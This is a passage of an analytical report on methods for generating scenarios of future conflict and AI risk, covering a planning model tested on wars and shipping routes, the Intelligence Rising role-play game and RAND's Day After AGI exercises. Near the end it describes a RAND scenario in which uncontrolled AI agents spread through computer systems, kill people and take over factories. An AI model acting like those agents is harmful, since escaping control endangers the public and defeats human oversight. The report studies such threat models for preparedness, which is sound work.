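| Russia–Ukraine | Tense | War from February 2022 |
| Iran–Israel | Hostile | Strikes in April and October 2024, war in June 2025 |
| Iran–US | Hostile | Strikes from 22 to 24 June 2025 |
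| Iran–Ukraine | Hostile | No war |
| Russia–US | Tense | No war |

Three of the five pairs fought, and each of their wars ends one of the scenarios. None of the other ten pairs fought. Five pairs picked at random from the 15 would include all three that fought only about 2% of the time, so the result looks impressive at first.

It is much less so given the starting ratings. Seven pairs were already tense or hostile in January 2021, and all five of Polyscene's pairs were among them. A random choice of five from those seven would include all three wars 29% of the time. A rule that any tense or hostile pair might fight would also have caught all three, with four false alarms to Polyscene's two. The planning improved on that rule by leaving out China–US and Russia–Israel, but most of the accuracy came from the week of news.

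The team also built the model in 2026, when it knew what had happened. Five of the six countries it chose fought in at least one of the three wars, but an analyst in January 2021 might just as easily have chosen India, Pakistan or North Korea. To limit hindsight, Abdelwahed and colleagues used only news and figures from before the starting date, and set the thresholds for the ratings on cases from 2020. But they still decided in 2026 which actions to include, what each one required and how many events to allow. They also applied a looser standard for conflict to the results than to the starting ratings. A pair of countries was rated as in conflict at the start only if each side had used force at least 280 times in a week, while a two-day exchange of strikes counted as a war in the results. They present the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test.

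The events leading to the wars are less convincing than the endings, though a planner would need those events to know what to watch for. In the scenario that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Russia makes demands and masses its forces, as it did in 2021. But Ukraine also appeals to Iran for help, whereas in reality Iran supplied Russia with attack drones. The program returns the first acceptable story it finds for each ending, so a correct ending is little evidence that the path to it is right.

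The limit on the number of events also affects the results. All three wars overlapped at times, but five events are too few for Russia to fight Ukraine while Iran fights Israel or the US. With seven events, the program found 11 endings, including one with the Russia–Ukraine and Iran–US wars together. Allowing more events captures more of what happened, but also adds more that didn't happen. A set of endings published now for the years to 2031 would be a fairer test, because nobody could adjust the rules to fit the outcome.

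### Four shipping routes

The second case concerns manufacturers and a refiner that depend on the Suez Canal, the Panama Canal, the port of Baltimore or the Strait of Hormuz. An ending records whether the route is closed, whether ships have diverted, and whether the buyer has stopped production. Polyscene found the same three endings for all four routes: the route closed, ships diverted, or both.

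Real disruptions matched one of these endings at three of the routes. Attacks in the Red Sea began diverting ships from Suez in December 2023, a ship brought down Baltimore's Key Bridge in March 2024 and closed the port, and a drought led the shipping company Maersk to move some Panama cargo by rail. But if a route can be open or closed and ships can divert or not, the three endings cover every combination except no disruption, so any disruption that did not stop a factory was bound to match one of them.

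The causes were often wrong. For both Suez and Panama, Polyscene attributed the diversion to a blockage that the authorities later cleared, and its Panama ships went round South America because the model contained no railway. It also missed production stoppages, the outcome that would have mattered most to a manufacturer. In January 2024, Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin all stopped production at European plants because parts or materials were late. In the model, a stoppage requires a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, which already exceed the budget of five events. Abdelwahed and colleagues suggest that a larger budget could produce a stoppage, but their runs with six and seven events still found only three endings for Suez.

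An event that the analyst leaves out can never appear, however many sequences the computer searches. Morphological analysis has the same weakness with drivers.

### Uses on AI risk so far

Of these methods, only morphological analysis has been used much to study AI risk. Studies with more drivers have checked their consistency less thoroughly. The British government checked all the outcomes of its five drivers against one another, Özcan and colleagues looked for contradictions among nine drivers, and Kilian and colleagues, who had 14, relied on averages of separate ratings.

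Work on AI risk has mostly recommended cross-impact methods rather than applied them. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) proposes that companies building human-level AI use cross-impact analysis. In this older relative of cross-impact balance, experts estimate how one event changes the likelihood of another. A company could use it before an important decision, or to understand how competition might develop over several years. The paper also refers to a 2023 study that used the technique to generate scenarios of the global AI landscape. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists the technique among measures for managing the risks of general-purpose AI, but does not apply it. Ross and Ross used their simulated panel for energy policy, and Polyscene's two cases are about wars and shipping.

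Applying Polyscene to AI would take a good deal of preparation. For the wars, Polyscene could use a ready-made list of political events. Shipping had no such list, so Polyscene assembled 17 types of action from several sources and set its own requirements for each. An AI version would need actions such as stealing a model, hiding a test result or seizing a company, and a numerical statement of what every government and laboratory wants. It would also need to represent what each of them believes. In Polyscene, whether an action is possible depends on the actual state of the world, but a government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to build superintelligence may act on that belief.

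## How role-play generates AI futures

Players in a role-play form the false beliefs that Polyscene leaves out, without anyone having to program them. For example, one player hides a project, another guesses wrongly what it is, and the rest of the story follows from the guess. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) argued in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* that such games can explore possible futures of AI and train the people who will have to make decisions about it. They developed their own game, Intelligence Rising, through two years of trials.

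### Acting out a chain of reactions

Someone who forecasts a conflict alone has to guess the first move, the other side's reply, the reply to that, and so on until someone gives way. If two governments take turns and have four options at every move, six moves allow 4⁶, or 4,096, sequences. In *Role Playing*, Armstrong (2001) gave this difficulty as a reason to act the conflict out. Each player only has to decide what to do next, and by then knows how the others have responded. A single game follows one sequence, chosen by people with opposing aims as they react to one another, so role-play doesn't cover the possibilities as morphological analysis tries to.

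Playing a role also changes how people interpret evidence. Armstrong describes a 1961 experiment in which people given the same figures made different forecasts depending on whether they played a cost analyst or a market analyst. A scenario writer has to interpret the evidence for every actor, and may give them all much the same view of it.

Edward Parson, a Harvard policy scholar who had designed a game about a climate treaty, called the unknown responses of other actors "strategic uncertainties" in *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* (1996). He thought they mattered most when the other actors were few and large. For instance, nobody can work out the effect of an American carbon tax without asking what the oil exporters' cartel would do. He found that computer models handled such questions poorly. Expert panels tend to avoid them because speculating about what a particular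 government might do is liable to offend someone in the room.

Two of Parson's examples show what a game can reveal. In an American military exercise about a Soviet invasion of northern Iran, one planner realised that Tehran had ten times as much usable jet fuel as everyone had thought, because households cooked with kerosene. In a 1990 simulation of a reform of Britain's National Health Service, players who had to buy care on a tight budget pressed the hospitals to lower its quality. Nobody had anticipated that the new institutions would therefore have to agree on measures of quality in advance. A good researcher could have discovered the kerosene supply without a game, but the pressure on quality came from players responding to one another's incentives, which is the kind of result Avin and colleagues hoped for. Parson picked these cases as successes, though, and he described the results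 of the few environmental games held by then as real but modest.

### When role-play is suitable

Avin and colleagues took three conditions for using role-play from a 1996 book chapter by Parson and added two from Armstrong. Parson also required the stakes to be high enough to justify the expense, and few people who study AI risk would dispute that they are.

His three conditions concern the decisions. Important outcomes must depend on several actors whose choices affect one another, as when a laboratory stops publishing because it expects a rival to copy its results. The available choices must also be unclear or poorly known. A president who learns that a company is close to building an extremely powerful AI could tax the company, seize it, share its work with allies or do nothing, and no list of options would be complete. Game theory needs a complete list of options and a value for every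 outcome before it can start, whereas a player in a role-play can announce a move that nobody had considered.

Finally, many complex organisations may have to work together. A treaty to limit AI training would involve chipmakers, cloud companies, inspectors, intelligence agencies and several legislatures. AI meets this condition, but a small game reproduces it badly. Two players representing the American government can agree in five minutes on a policy that would take Congress and a dozen agencies a year.

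Armstrong argued that role-play suits situations involving large changes and conflict. Experts find it hard to predict how people will respond to events outside their experience, and he expected acting out the situation to be more realistic than their judgement. Advanced AI is outside everyone's experience, including the players'. A former diplomat playing the Chinese president can draw on how governments have behaved when they feared falling behind, but she has no comparable knowledge of what a superhuman AI could do. The designers have to supply that, so on this point role-play has no advantage over a written scenario.

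Conflict can mean that the parties want opposite things, or that they want the same thing but disagree about how to get it. For example, two companies may both fear losing control of AI, but one wants everyone to pause and the other wants to build advanced AI first. Armstrong set this condition because experts are probably better at working out what the parties should do than what they will do. Avin and colleagues give a different reason, that friction makes players more inventive. The two reasons can be at odds, because an inventive move makes a game more surprising but may also be unlike anything a real government would do.

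Armstrong also said that only a few parties should interact, ideally two, a condition that Avin and colleagues leave out. With many parties, it is hard to make the game match the real situation. Washington and Lee University in Virginia has long staged mock conventions, with people representing states and interest groups, to predict whom a party will nominate for president. In 12 contests that pollsters also covered, these elaborate role-plays did no better than the polls, with each getting eight right.

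This fits awkwardly with Parson's large numbers of organisations. As a compromise, Intelligence Rising has four teams, two representing governments and two representing companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues defend this choice by pointing to the early games, in which actors that neither developed nor directly governed advanced AI had few options and rarely affected the outcome. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the facilitator decided what those actors' moves achieved.

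### The first free games

Avin tried the idea in July 2017 with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. *Intelligence Rising*, a short history of the game by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, mentions a three-person role-play at the institute that "did not end well". Over the next two years, Avin and his collaborators held more than 30 events, each with three to 70 participants.

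In these games, the players usually chose their own roles and could attempt anything they thought of. Many played parts of governments or companies, including armies and health services, and others played think tanks, the EU or the UN. Sometimes the facilitator met each player beforehand for 15 to 30 minutes to develop the role and find out which strategic questions interested them. The players tried to bring about the world their character would want, within the limits a real actor would face.

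Each game had four to eight turns, each representing one or two years, and the scenario began between 2020 and 2028. In every turn, the players negotiated and then acted, partly in private and partly in public. They might launch a research project, break up a technology company, poach a rival's scientists or interfere with a chip factory. The facilitator decided what each action achieved, sometimes using a random number, and opened the next turn by describing how the world had changed.

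Players were supposed to choose actions that were realistic but not too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10% likely. This adds the kind of shock that critics found lacking in AI 2027. If real actors do something this unlikely in a tenth of their decisions, the chance of 40 decisions without a surprise is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. A 40-action game that follows the rule has about four surprises, which is much more typical. But the 10% is the player's own estimate, and a player who knows little about the Chinese government can't easily tell a surprising action from an impossible one.

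In one game in Cambridge, the three players acted as the presidents of the US, China and the EU. The game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, though social programmes such as a basic income kept most people content. Several sources had told the *New York Times* that someone had built human-level AI, and their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. China was about to found a small city on Mars. The Mars plan may owe as much to the facilitator as to the players, because the facilitator decided how fast technology advanced and what the players' actions led to.

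After the last turn, the facilitator revealed what had happened in secret. The players assessed how well their characters had done and said what had surprised them and which rulings they disputed. Parson regards this kind of debriefing as an important safeguard, because living through a vivid crisis makes people too confident in lessons drawn from a single case. It also lets the players correct the facilitator. A player who has worked in an AI laboratory can object that a project would have taken three years instead of one, and the group can then discuss how much of the story depended on the shorter timeline.

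### What free play hid

Avin and colleagues list 21 topics that came up in at least one free game, from espionage and the chip supply to religion, social robots and AI's effect on the environment. A game often touched on five or more. They had wanted this breadth, but it made patterns hard to find. There are 20,349 ways to choose five topics from 21, so 30 games might never cover the same five twice. The games also differed in their roles, starting dates and numbers of players. If a treaty held in one game and collapsed in another, any of those differences could be the reason.

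According to *Parson* (2007), a blog post about Parson's chapter, he considered games unsuitable for most experiments because they are so hard to repeat under controlled conditions.

The designers therefore made a semi-structured version with eight fixed roles, two each for the American government, the Chinese government, Alphabet and Tencent. Each government had a president and a defence minister, and each company had a chief executive and the head of an AI laboratory. Players divided a limited resource called "talent", which represented researchers, between projects and rolled one die for each unit. A single number, "world chaos", tracked global instability, including harm from AI and the danger that excitement about AI would distract governments from problems such as climate change. The designers also chose which questions the game should explore, such as when a laboratory would keep its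 research secret and how others would respond if they suspected it.

Patterns began to emerge after a small number of these games. Cooperation on safety seemed to help everyone and was often necessary for a good outcome. It was easier to establish early, or after an accident had given the players a common threat. Various alliances proved stable, including some between the heads of rival laboratories. In almost every game, the players kept pursuing more advanced AI with all the resources they could spare, even after earlier advances had proved dangerous.

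A narrower game makes such patterns visible, but it also helps to create them. Giving players a chart of technologies and a stock of researchers to assign to it encourages them to advance along the chart. In a free game, the same players might have played bishops or trade unionists and pursued other goals. Fixed roles also make religion or the environment less likely to come up. Some players worked around the structure by inventing new products or founding organisations. Still, a pattern from the semi-structured game is a finding about four powerful actors in a technology race, and it is hard to tell from the free games whether it holds more widely.

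CSER also gives practical reasons for the change. Fixed rules made the experience more consistent, let a wider range of people take part fully and required less expertise from the facilitator.

### The rules of Intelligence Rising

The structured game took shape at a five-day workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019. A second workshop followed in February 2020, and the designers began testing an online version that April. The game's core rules then stayed much the same until 2024.

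Each turn represents two years. Every team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and decides what its AI researchers will work on. The limit forces a government to choose between, say, preparing for an election and negotiating a treaty. Teams choose without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves all the choices together. Teams can keep research or policy actions secret, but *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the designers' briefing for players, requires at least one of the two policy actions to be public.

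The game tracks six main quantities.

| Quantity | Use in the game |
|---|---|
| Hard power | Military action against other actors |
| Soft power | Influencing opinion, passing laws, attracting researchers |
| Cyber power | Hacking other teams and defending against them |
| Budget | Hiring, and buying more of the three powers |
| AI talent | Research and product development; stands for researchers, data and computing power |
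| Global stability | Shared by all teams; starts at 7 out of 10 |

The technology tree shows which advances depend on which others. Basic research opens up products and capabilities, and each of these changes a team's resources. In the briefing's examples, a general language model brings one unit of talent, a product that continues a user's text brings one unit of budget, and automated propaganda brings one unit of soft power. Radically transformative AI (RTAI), which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, is at the top of the tree. It could be either a single system that pursues its own goals or a large collection of specialised AI services.

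A team can win by developing RTAI safely, or by keeping one of its powers or its budget three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if a team develops RTAI without sufficient safety measures.

The facilitator settles most actions with six-sided dice, and a 5 or 6 counts as a success. Each die therefore succeeds a third of the time, and the chance of at least one success is

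1 − (2/3)ⁿ, where n is the number of dice

This gives 33% for one die, 70% for three and 91% for six. More power or talent helps, but an action can always fail.

Some events have their own procedures. The US holds an election every two turns, and the facilitator rolls for the result after considering the economy, unrest and any foreign interference. If the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each team whether it will comply. Cheating is harder if the teams have put effort into verification.

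When a team is ready to deploy RTAI, the facilitator usually asks whether it would rather wait. If the team goes ahead, a final roll determines whether the system is safe. Teams prepare for this roll by researching the safety technologies on the tree, although facilitators have differed in how they judge a system's safety. If several teams deploy RTAI, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, two systems will both be safe 64% of the time, and three will all be safe 51% of the time.

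The online version used shared slides and a chat platform, and introduced the formal conditions for winning and losing. It also simplified the technology tree into two lanes, one for language and models of the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The designers added "concerns", harmful side effects of particular AI products that players can try to reduce. When in-person games resumed in 2022, the facilitators found players more engaged and creative around a table than on video, though they did not think this directly affected the stories.

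In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which reflects newer research on governing the most advanced AI. If it works like the technology tree, it gives governments ready-made policies, some of which build on others. This would help players who can't think of a policy, but it might also steer them towards ideas that researchers already favour. Gruetzemacher and colleagues considered the change significant and left games with the policy tree out of their later study of 43 games.

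### One turn from choices to results

The following turn is an invented illustration that combines the rules above with made-up numbers. It is the second turn of the game, and global stability is still at 7. The teams have made these choices:

| Team | First action (public) | Second action | AI talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Asks Congress to fund inspections of AI laboratories | Offers more visas to researchers (public) | Safety research |
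| Chinese government | Proposes joint research on AI safety | Breaks into Alphabet's network to copy its work (secret) | Safety research |
| Alphabet | Opens a laboratory in Europe | Lobbies Congress against inspections (secret) | Three units on a new language technology (secret) |
| Tencent | Recruits researchers through its video games | Funds university scholarships (public) | Two units on a writing assistant (public) |

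The facilitator resolves Alphabet's research before China's theft attempt, because China can only steal a breakthrough that exists. Resolving the theft first would protect anything Alphabet discovers this turn. Alphabet rolls three dice, one for each unit of talent, and needs one success. It rolls 2, 5 and 6, and the facilitator privately tells the Alphabet players that the project has worked.

China has four points of cyber power and Alphabet has two. The facilitator could let China roll four dice and require one success, which would give the theft an 80% chance. She could require two successes because a leading laboratory guards its network well, which would cut the chance to 41%. Or she could let Alphabet defend with two dice and require China to get more successes than Alphabet, which would make the chance 55%. All three rulings are reasonable. She chooses the contest, China gets two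 successes to Alphabet's none, and the Chinese government gets the technology.

The American team would normally roll three dice for its bill, but the facilitator removes one because of Alphabet's lobbying, which reduces the chance of success from 70% to 56%. The dice show 3 and 4, so Congress refuses the money. Tencent gets one success and releases its writing assistant, which adds to its budget but also floods social media with fake messages. No team has done anything to prevent this, so the facilitator lowers global stability to 6.

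She then announces the new product, the defeat of the bill and China's proposal for joint safety research. No player decides whether Alphabet notices the break-in, but the next two years of the story depend heavily on that ruling. If Alphabet notices, it may tell the American government, which will probably reject the Chinese proposal. If it doesn't, the US may spend the next turn negotiating with a rival it wrongly believes is behind.

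### Limits of the design

Avin and colleagues acknowledge that players see the future only from positions of power. People who lose their jobs to AI appear in the game mainly as a fall in global stability or as unrest before an election, and no player represents them. Other role-plays have given players the perspective of marginalised groups, and Avin and colleagues suggest extending theirs to do the same. The choice of large companies also caused a problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that start-ups built many of the most innovative AI systems, but in the game they appear only as outside shocks.

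The game also assumes that AI advances quickly. The designers doubted that anyone could convincingly play the politics of 2050 or 2100, so they fitted the story into about a decade, which also made it more dramatic. They told players about this bias in every debriefing. The pace was faster than their own median forecasts in 2019, but by 2024 it had turned out closer to reality than they had expected.

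Turn length may now be a bigger problem than overall speed. Parson warned that long steps between decisions make a game feel arbitrary. With two policy actions every two years, a government acts once a year on average. When competing laboratories are a month or two apart, the lead could change several times within one turn, and the facilitator has to decide when each event happened.

Players often don't know their roles well enough. Most have some idea of what an American president wants and can do, but fewer know this about the head of an AI laboratory. Armstrong would probably be less worried, since the limited evidence he found, including a 1977 review in which political role-plays gave similar results with experts and novices, suggested that casting makes little difference. That evidence predates games in which players direct AI research, where knowledge may matter more. As technologies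 accumulated in the early structured games, the number of options overwhelmed some players, who picked a project at random, settled for the first one that seemed good enough or aimed for a single distant goal. Avin and colleagues thought real decision-makers might face the same difficulty if AI progress speeds up, but a random choice by a player who doesn't understand the options is still poor evidence of what a laboratory would do.

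## What repeated games have shown, and how much of it was built in

Between September 2020 and July 2024, three facilitators ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising over almost 200 hours. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that teams repeatedly raced, stole from one another and broke their agreements. No team that was ready to deploy the most powerful AI chose to wait because of safety concerns. Some of these results come from how people behave under pressure, but the rules of the game made others nearly certain.

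### Evidence from 43 games

Shahar Avin ran 20 of the games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, some of them together. All three helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, led the session in which the others pooled their reflections. Beforehand, he gave each facilitator a summary of the forms they had filled in after their games. The forms recorded what had happened at each stage and how strongly each of eleven themes, such as espionage or agreements between states, had featured. Each facilitator answered three questions alone, and then they sorted all the answers into clusters together.

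The facilitators had filled in the form for only 17 games. They had also written reports for some clients, but much of the evidence is their memory of games, some played nearly four years earlier. People probably remember a nuclear war better than a quiet treaty, which could make the games sound more dramatic than they were. The paper gives few counts and mostly describes patterns as happening in "most games" or "quite a few games". Agreement between the facilitators is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because they had been exchanging lessons throughout those years.

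Groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth. Of the 43 games, 21 were for groups in Britain, seven were for groups in the United States, and eight were fully remote. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or AI governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, which draw on a movement whose members tend to worry about AI risk. Players like these know what an AI company might do, which makes their moves more realistic, but they have also read many of the same arguments about how an AI race would go.

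### How a typical game went

In the first few turns, companies competed for researchers, and governments used their cyber power to spy on the companies. The Chinese government and the Chinese company usually acted as one team. The American government had to work harder to win over its companies, which often asked for favourable regulation in return and sometimes acted without telling it. By the middle of the game, each side was setting up joint organisations, such as a partnership between the American government and a technology company.

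Governments usually reacted late. Some government players were still working on misinformation and data privacy while companies were automating large numbers of jobs or approaching radically transformative AI (RTAI). Global stability typically fell from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. In around a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly to take over its chip factories. The invasions slowed Western companies but didn't stop them.

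Most of the damage came near the end of a game. A team would discover that a rival had stolen its years of careful research. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from deploying RTAI. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop RTAI jointly, and when one did, at least one team with plenty of researchers usually broke it in secret. Several teams often deployed RTAI in the final turn.

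The games that went well generally had early cooperation between states and a treaty with strong verification. In almost every game, somebody championed AI safety, but this did not guarantee a good outcome. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that the support for safety could reflect the players' own views or a team's wish to look good.

### Rules, rulings and choices

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list these patterns in a table, with the relevant game rule and an example from play for each. They don't say how much of each pattern the rule explains, but their table makes this easier to judge. In the table below, the first two columns condense some of their entries, and the third gives this report's judgement of where each pattern mainly comes from.

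| Pattern | Relevant rule | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| Stability falls as AI products spread | Products bring "concerns" that lower stability unless a team deals with them | Rules |
| One unsafe system among several ruins the outcome | Each RTAI system gets its own safety roll | Rules |
| Elections interrupt American strategy | The US votes every two turns | Rules, then how players portray the new president |
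| China nationalises companies more easily | None listed | Facilitators' rulings |
| Teams break agreements | The facilitator may ask each team in secret whether it complies | Players, after a prompt |
| Teams steal research | Cyber power and secret actions | Players, with tools the rules supply |
| The runner-up attacks the leader | Conditions for winning; hard, soft and cyber power | Players, in a contest the rules set up |
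| Teams form national blocs | The teams are governments and companies from two countries | Players |

Stability fell because of both the game's rules and the players' choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two companies releases one product a turn, and that each product lowers stability by one point unless a government uses a policy action to prevent it. If the governments do nothing, stability falls from 7 to 1 in three turns. The two governments have four actions a turn between them, so they could prevent the fall with half of their actions if every action succeeded. The designers write that they built the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early. The players decided what the governments did, and the governments seldom acted early.

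Even that is weak evidence about real governments. The facilitators found that government players often struggled to think of inventive regulation. A player has a few minutes and one or two teammates, while a real ministry has thousands of staff, years of records and much slower procedures, so real governments could be more or less inventive than the players. Comparing these games with the later ones that used the policy tree might show whether a lack of ideas was the problem.

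The finding about nationalisation depends most on the facilitators' decisions. When the American team tried to take over a company, the facilitators required extra checks, such as a roll for opposition in Congress or a contest representing a legal challenge. If an action has a 70% chance of success and must then pass a check with even odds, its chance falls to 35%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that complete nationalisation was less common in the US and that China therefore coordinated its companies more successfully. The games add little evidence for this difference between the two political systems, because the facilitators already believed in it when they set the odds, though they may well be right.

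The cause of broken agreements is harder to identify. If four teams sign a treaty and each independently has an 80% chance of keeping it, the chance that at least one breaks it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Agreements can therefore break often even if the players aren't especially treacherous. The facilitator's secret question also reminds every team that cheating is possible. Real governments hardly need reminding, but they would have to organise the cheating and hide it from inspectors for years, whereas a player only has to answer the question.

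The players seem to have formed the national blocs themselves. The facilitators introduced the Chinese teams as separate, and nobody told them to work together, but their players often spent most of the game around the same table. The list of teams may still have encouraged the blocs. In the earlier version with eight roles, some of the stable alliances were between the heads of rival laboratories, who each had their own player. Once a whole company became one team, a friendship between two scientists in different countries had less chance to affect the game.

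### Who plays China

Players tended to portray the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, and as more predictable. When China won, teams had often done as much as possible to reduce the safety risk. Over the years, the facilitators became more accepting of a Chinese victory in an AI race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states.

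Most of the players were European or American, though, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that a confident portrayal is necessarily accurate. They also found that American players were bad at switching from a president of one party to a president of the other, a much smaller change than playing a Chinese role. The results therefore reflect how Westerners interested in AI risk imagine Beijing. They can help people notice their own assumptions, but they are weak evidence about China.

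The same applies to elections. Games tended to end badly after a Republican replaced a Democrat in the White House, because other states stopped trusting American promises. The rule only requires an election and gives a rough method for deciding it. The players decided what the new president did, and their portrayals varied widely.

### Finding out what the rules imply

If a designer assumes that research is easy to steal, that AI products cause harm and that whoever finishes first can win, the game already describes a race, and playing it mostly repeats those assumptions. But people can also find consequences of the rules that the designer had not worked out. For example, the facilitators noticed that building up military power was often less destabilising than building up cyber power. They suggest this is because armies grow in public, while teams can accumulate cyber power in secret. The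 rules allow secrecy, but they don't specify that rivals will find it more alarming than an army.

This kind of result is conditional. If states can hide their cyber power as easily as players can, and react to suspicion as players do, a secret build-up may be more dangerous than a visible one. Readers can look for real-world evidence on each condition. It would be misleading to leave out the conditions and report that 43 games have shown secret build-ups to be more dangerous.

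Two simple tests would help to separate the effects of the rules from those of the players' choices. The first is to have all the teams choose their actions at random. If stability still fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, the rules alone could explain the fall. The second is to change a single rule, such as giving each government four actions instead of two, and see which patterns remain. The study reports neither test, but it does call for other teams to design and run their own games, which would test whether the patterns depend on these three facilitators.

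### Why no team waited

In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team deploying RTAI the chance to delay because of safety concerns, and no team took it. This finding is the hardest to attribute to the designers' wishes, because they wanted players to take the danger seriously, as many did outside the game.

If 7% of teams were inclined to wait, the chance that 40 independent teams would all go ahead would be about 5%. The paper doesn't report exactly how many teams faced this choice, but the true share of players who would wait is probably small.

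However, a team could win by deploying RTAI, and teams often did so on the final turn, when waiting would have left them no other chance. Players also faced no lasting consequences for gambling with humanity's survival, while real executives would have to live with the result and would have years of further decisions ahead of them. But real executives would also have much more money and reputation at stake in going first. Experimenters who study repeated games often hide which round is the last so that players can't treat it differently. Continuing the game for a turn or two after the first deployment would serve the same purpose.

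Players were willing to stop earlier. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that pausing before RTAI often prevented a catastrophe, although they thought this might be less realistic. Postponing a project may be easier than holding back a finished system while a rival completes its own. If so, an agreement that relies on companies to hold back at the last moment would require them to do something that nobody in these games did.

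### A pace that turned out to be right

The designers had sped up AI progress in the game partly so that players would consider rapid progress, and the game's pace turned out to be more accurate than the designers' own median forecasts. Those forecasts were too slow, but that doesn't show that the game contained knowledge they lacked.

Suppose the designers' median date for some advance was 2030 and the game put it in 2026. The game's date would be more accurate if the advance arrived before 2028. The designers might have given that a 40% chance, in which case it should not have surprised them much. Anyone else who sped up the story, perhaps only to make it more exciting, would have looked just as prescient. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, experts and professional forecasters also underestimated AI progress in a large forecasting tournament in 2022, so almost any bias towards speed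 would have helped.

A good guess about speed doesn't support the game's politics either. Nobody has deployed RTAI, so there is no real endgame to compare with the thefts and attacks in the games. Some details of the technology race have already differed from the game, including the large role of start-ups and the sudden popularity of ChatGPT, which the designers did not specifically foresee. They noticed the match in pace only afterwards. A list of the game's 2020 predictions, with every hit and miss, would be more informative.

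### RAND's fixed crises

RAND's Day After AGI exercises give participants much less freedom. Each exercise has 10 to 16 participants, lasts two hours, has two turns, and requires no preparation. In most of the published exercises, participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which brings together the heads of the main security departments, and advise the American president. The facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the participants discuss options that their fictional staff have prepared. The scenario then moves forward and they advise the president again.

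*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same crisis scenario. In the first turn, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and robots, kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts water and power systems. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the participants learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. The agents' motives are unknown.

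In the first turn, participants wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. Because a government can't easily mobilise against China and ask for its help in the same week, participants looked for measures that would make sense in every case, such as isolating compromised data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

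RAND built part of this result into the exercise. Its scenario hides the attacker's identity and the facilitator invites participants to discuss it, so they were bound to consider it important. The more informative findings are that their preferred responses were incompatible and that they could still name some measures worth taking before they knew who the attacker was. The result supports investing in ways to trace an attack, although participants might have prioritized something else if the scenario had named the attacker from the start.

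*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another crisis in which participants' beliefs mattered. China launches a $200 billion project to build AGI within 12 months, and then an American company claims to have built it already and asks Washington for help. Over six runs, participants who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage seriously considered more aggressive options. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Players in Intelligence Rising faced a similar choice, but its rules made finishing first a way to win, whereas RAND's participants had to decide for themselves what finishing first was worth.

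RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in the series by October 2025, with more than 1,400 hours of participants' time. He described the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now refers to hundreds of simulations. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers one of the larger published sets, with ten runs and 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several states and other groups try to obtain similar weapons. Participants gave the highest priority to better systems for detecting outbreaks early.

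### What a fixed opening gains and loses

When every group faces the same crisis, differences between their answers must come from the people, the facilitator or chance. The four Robot Insurgency groups had very different members. The third group consisted of nine junior analysts, two senior analysts and one current or former government staff member, while all 11 people in the fourth were current or former American officials. All four groups wanted a way to shut down vulnerable machines selectively, and in the second turn all four wanted to cooperate with China, which suggests these ideas don't depend on having worked in government. Two groups discussed how the public would react, and only one pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised the phone and internet networks needed to coordinate a response.

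Such counts are more useful than "most games", but four runs are very few. If only half of all possible groups would raise an issue, it would still come up in all four runs one time in 16. With ten runs, it would come up in all of them about one time in 1,000. The runs also differed slightly, because Smith and colleagues adjusted the scenario and the options as they learned from earlier runs.

A fixed opening also lets researchers compare countries. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, used the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, who played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and in the second turn a rival model with the same abilities and few safeguards became available for anyone to download.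 In all three countries, officials struggled to decide when a series of attacks becomes a national crisis. They also had no independent way to check the developer's claims about its model.

All three groups also worried about the embarrassment of acting against a company that their own government had promoted. This worry arose because the scenario said the state had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. An exercise about a foreign company would probably have raised other worries, perhaps about trade or diplomatic pressure. Using the same opening in three countries can show that officials respond to it in similar ways, but not that a real crisis would start like that.

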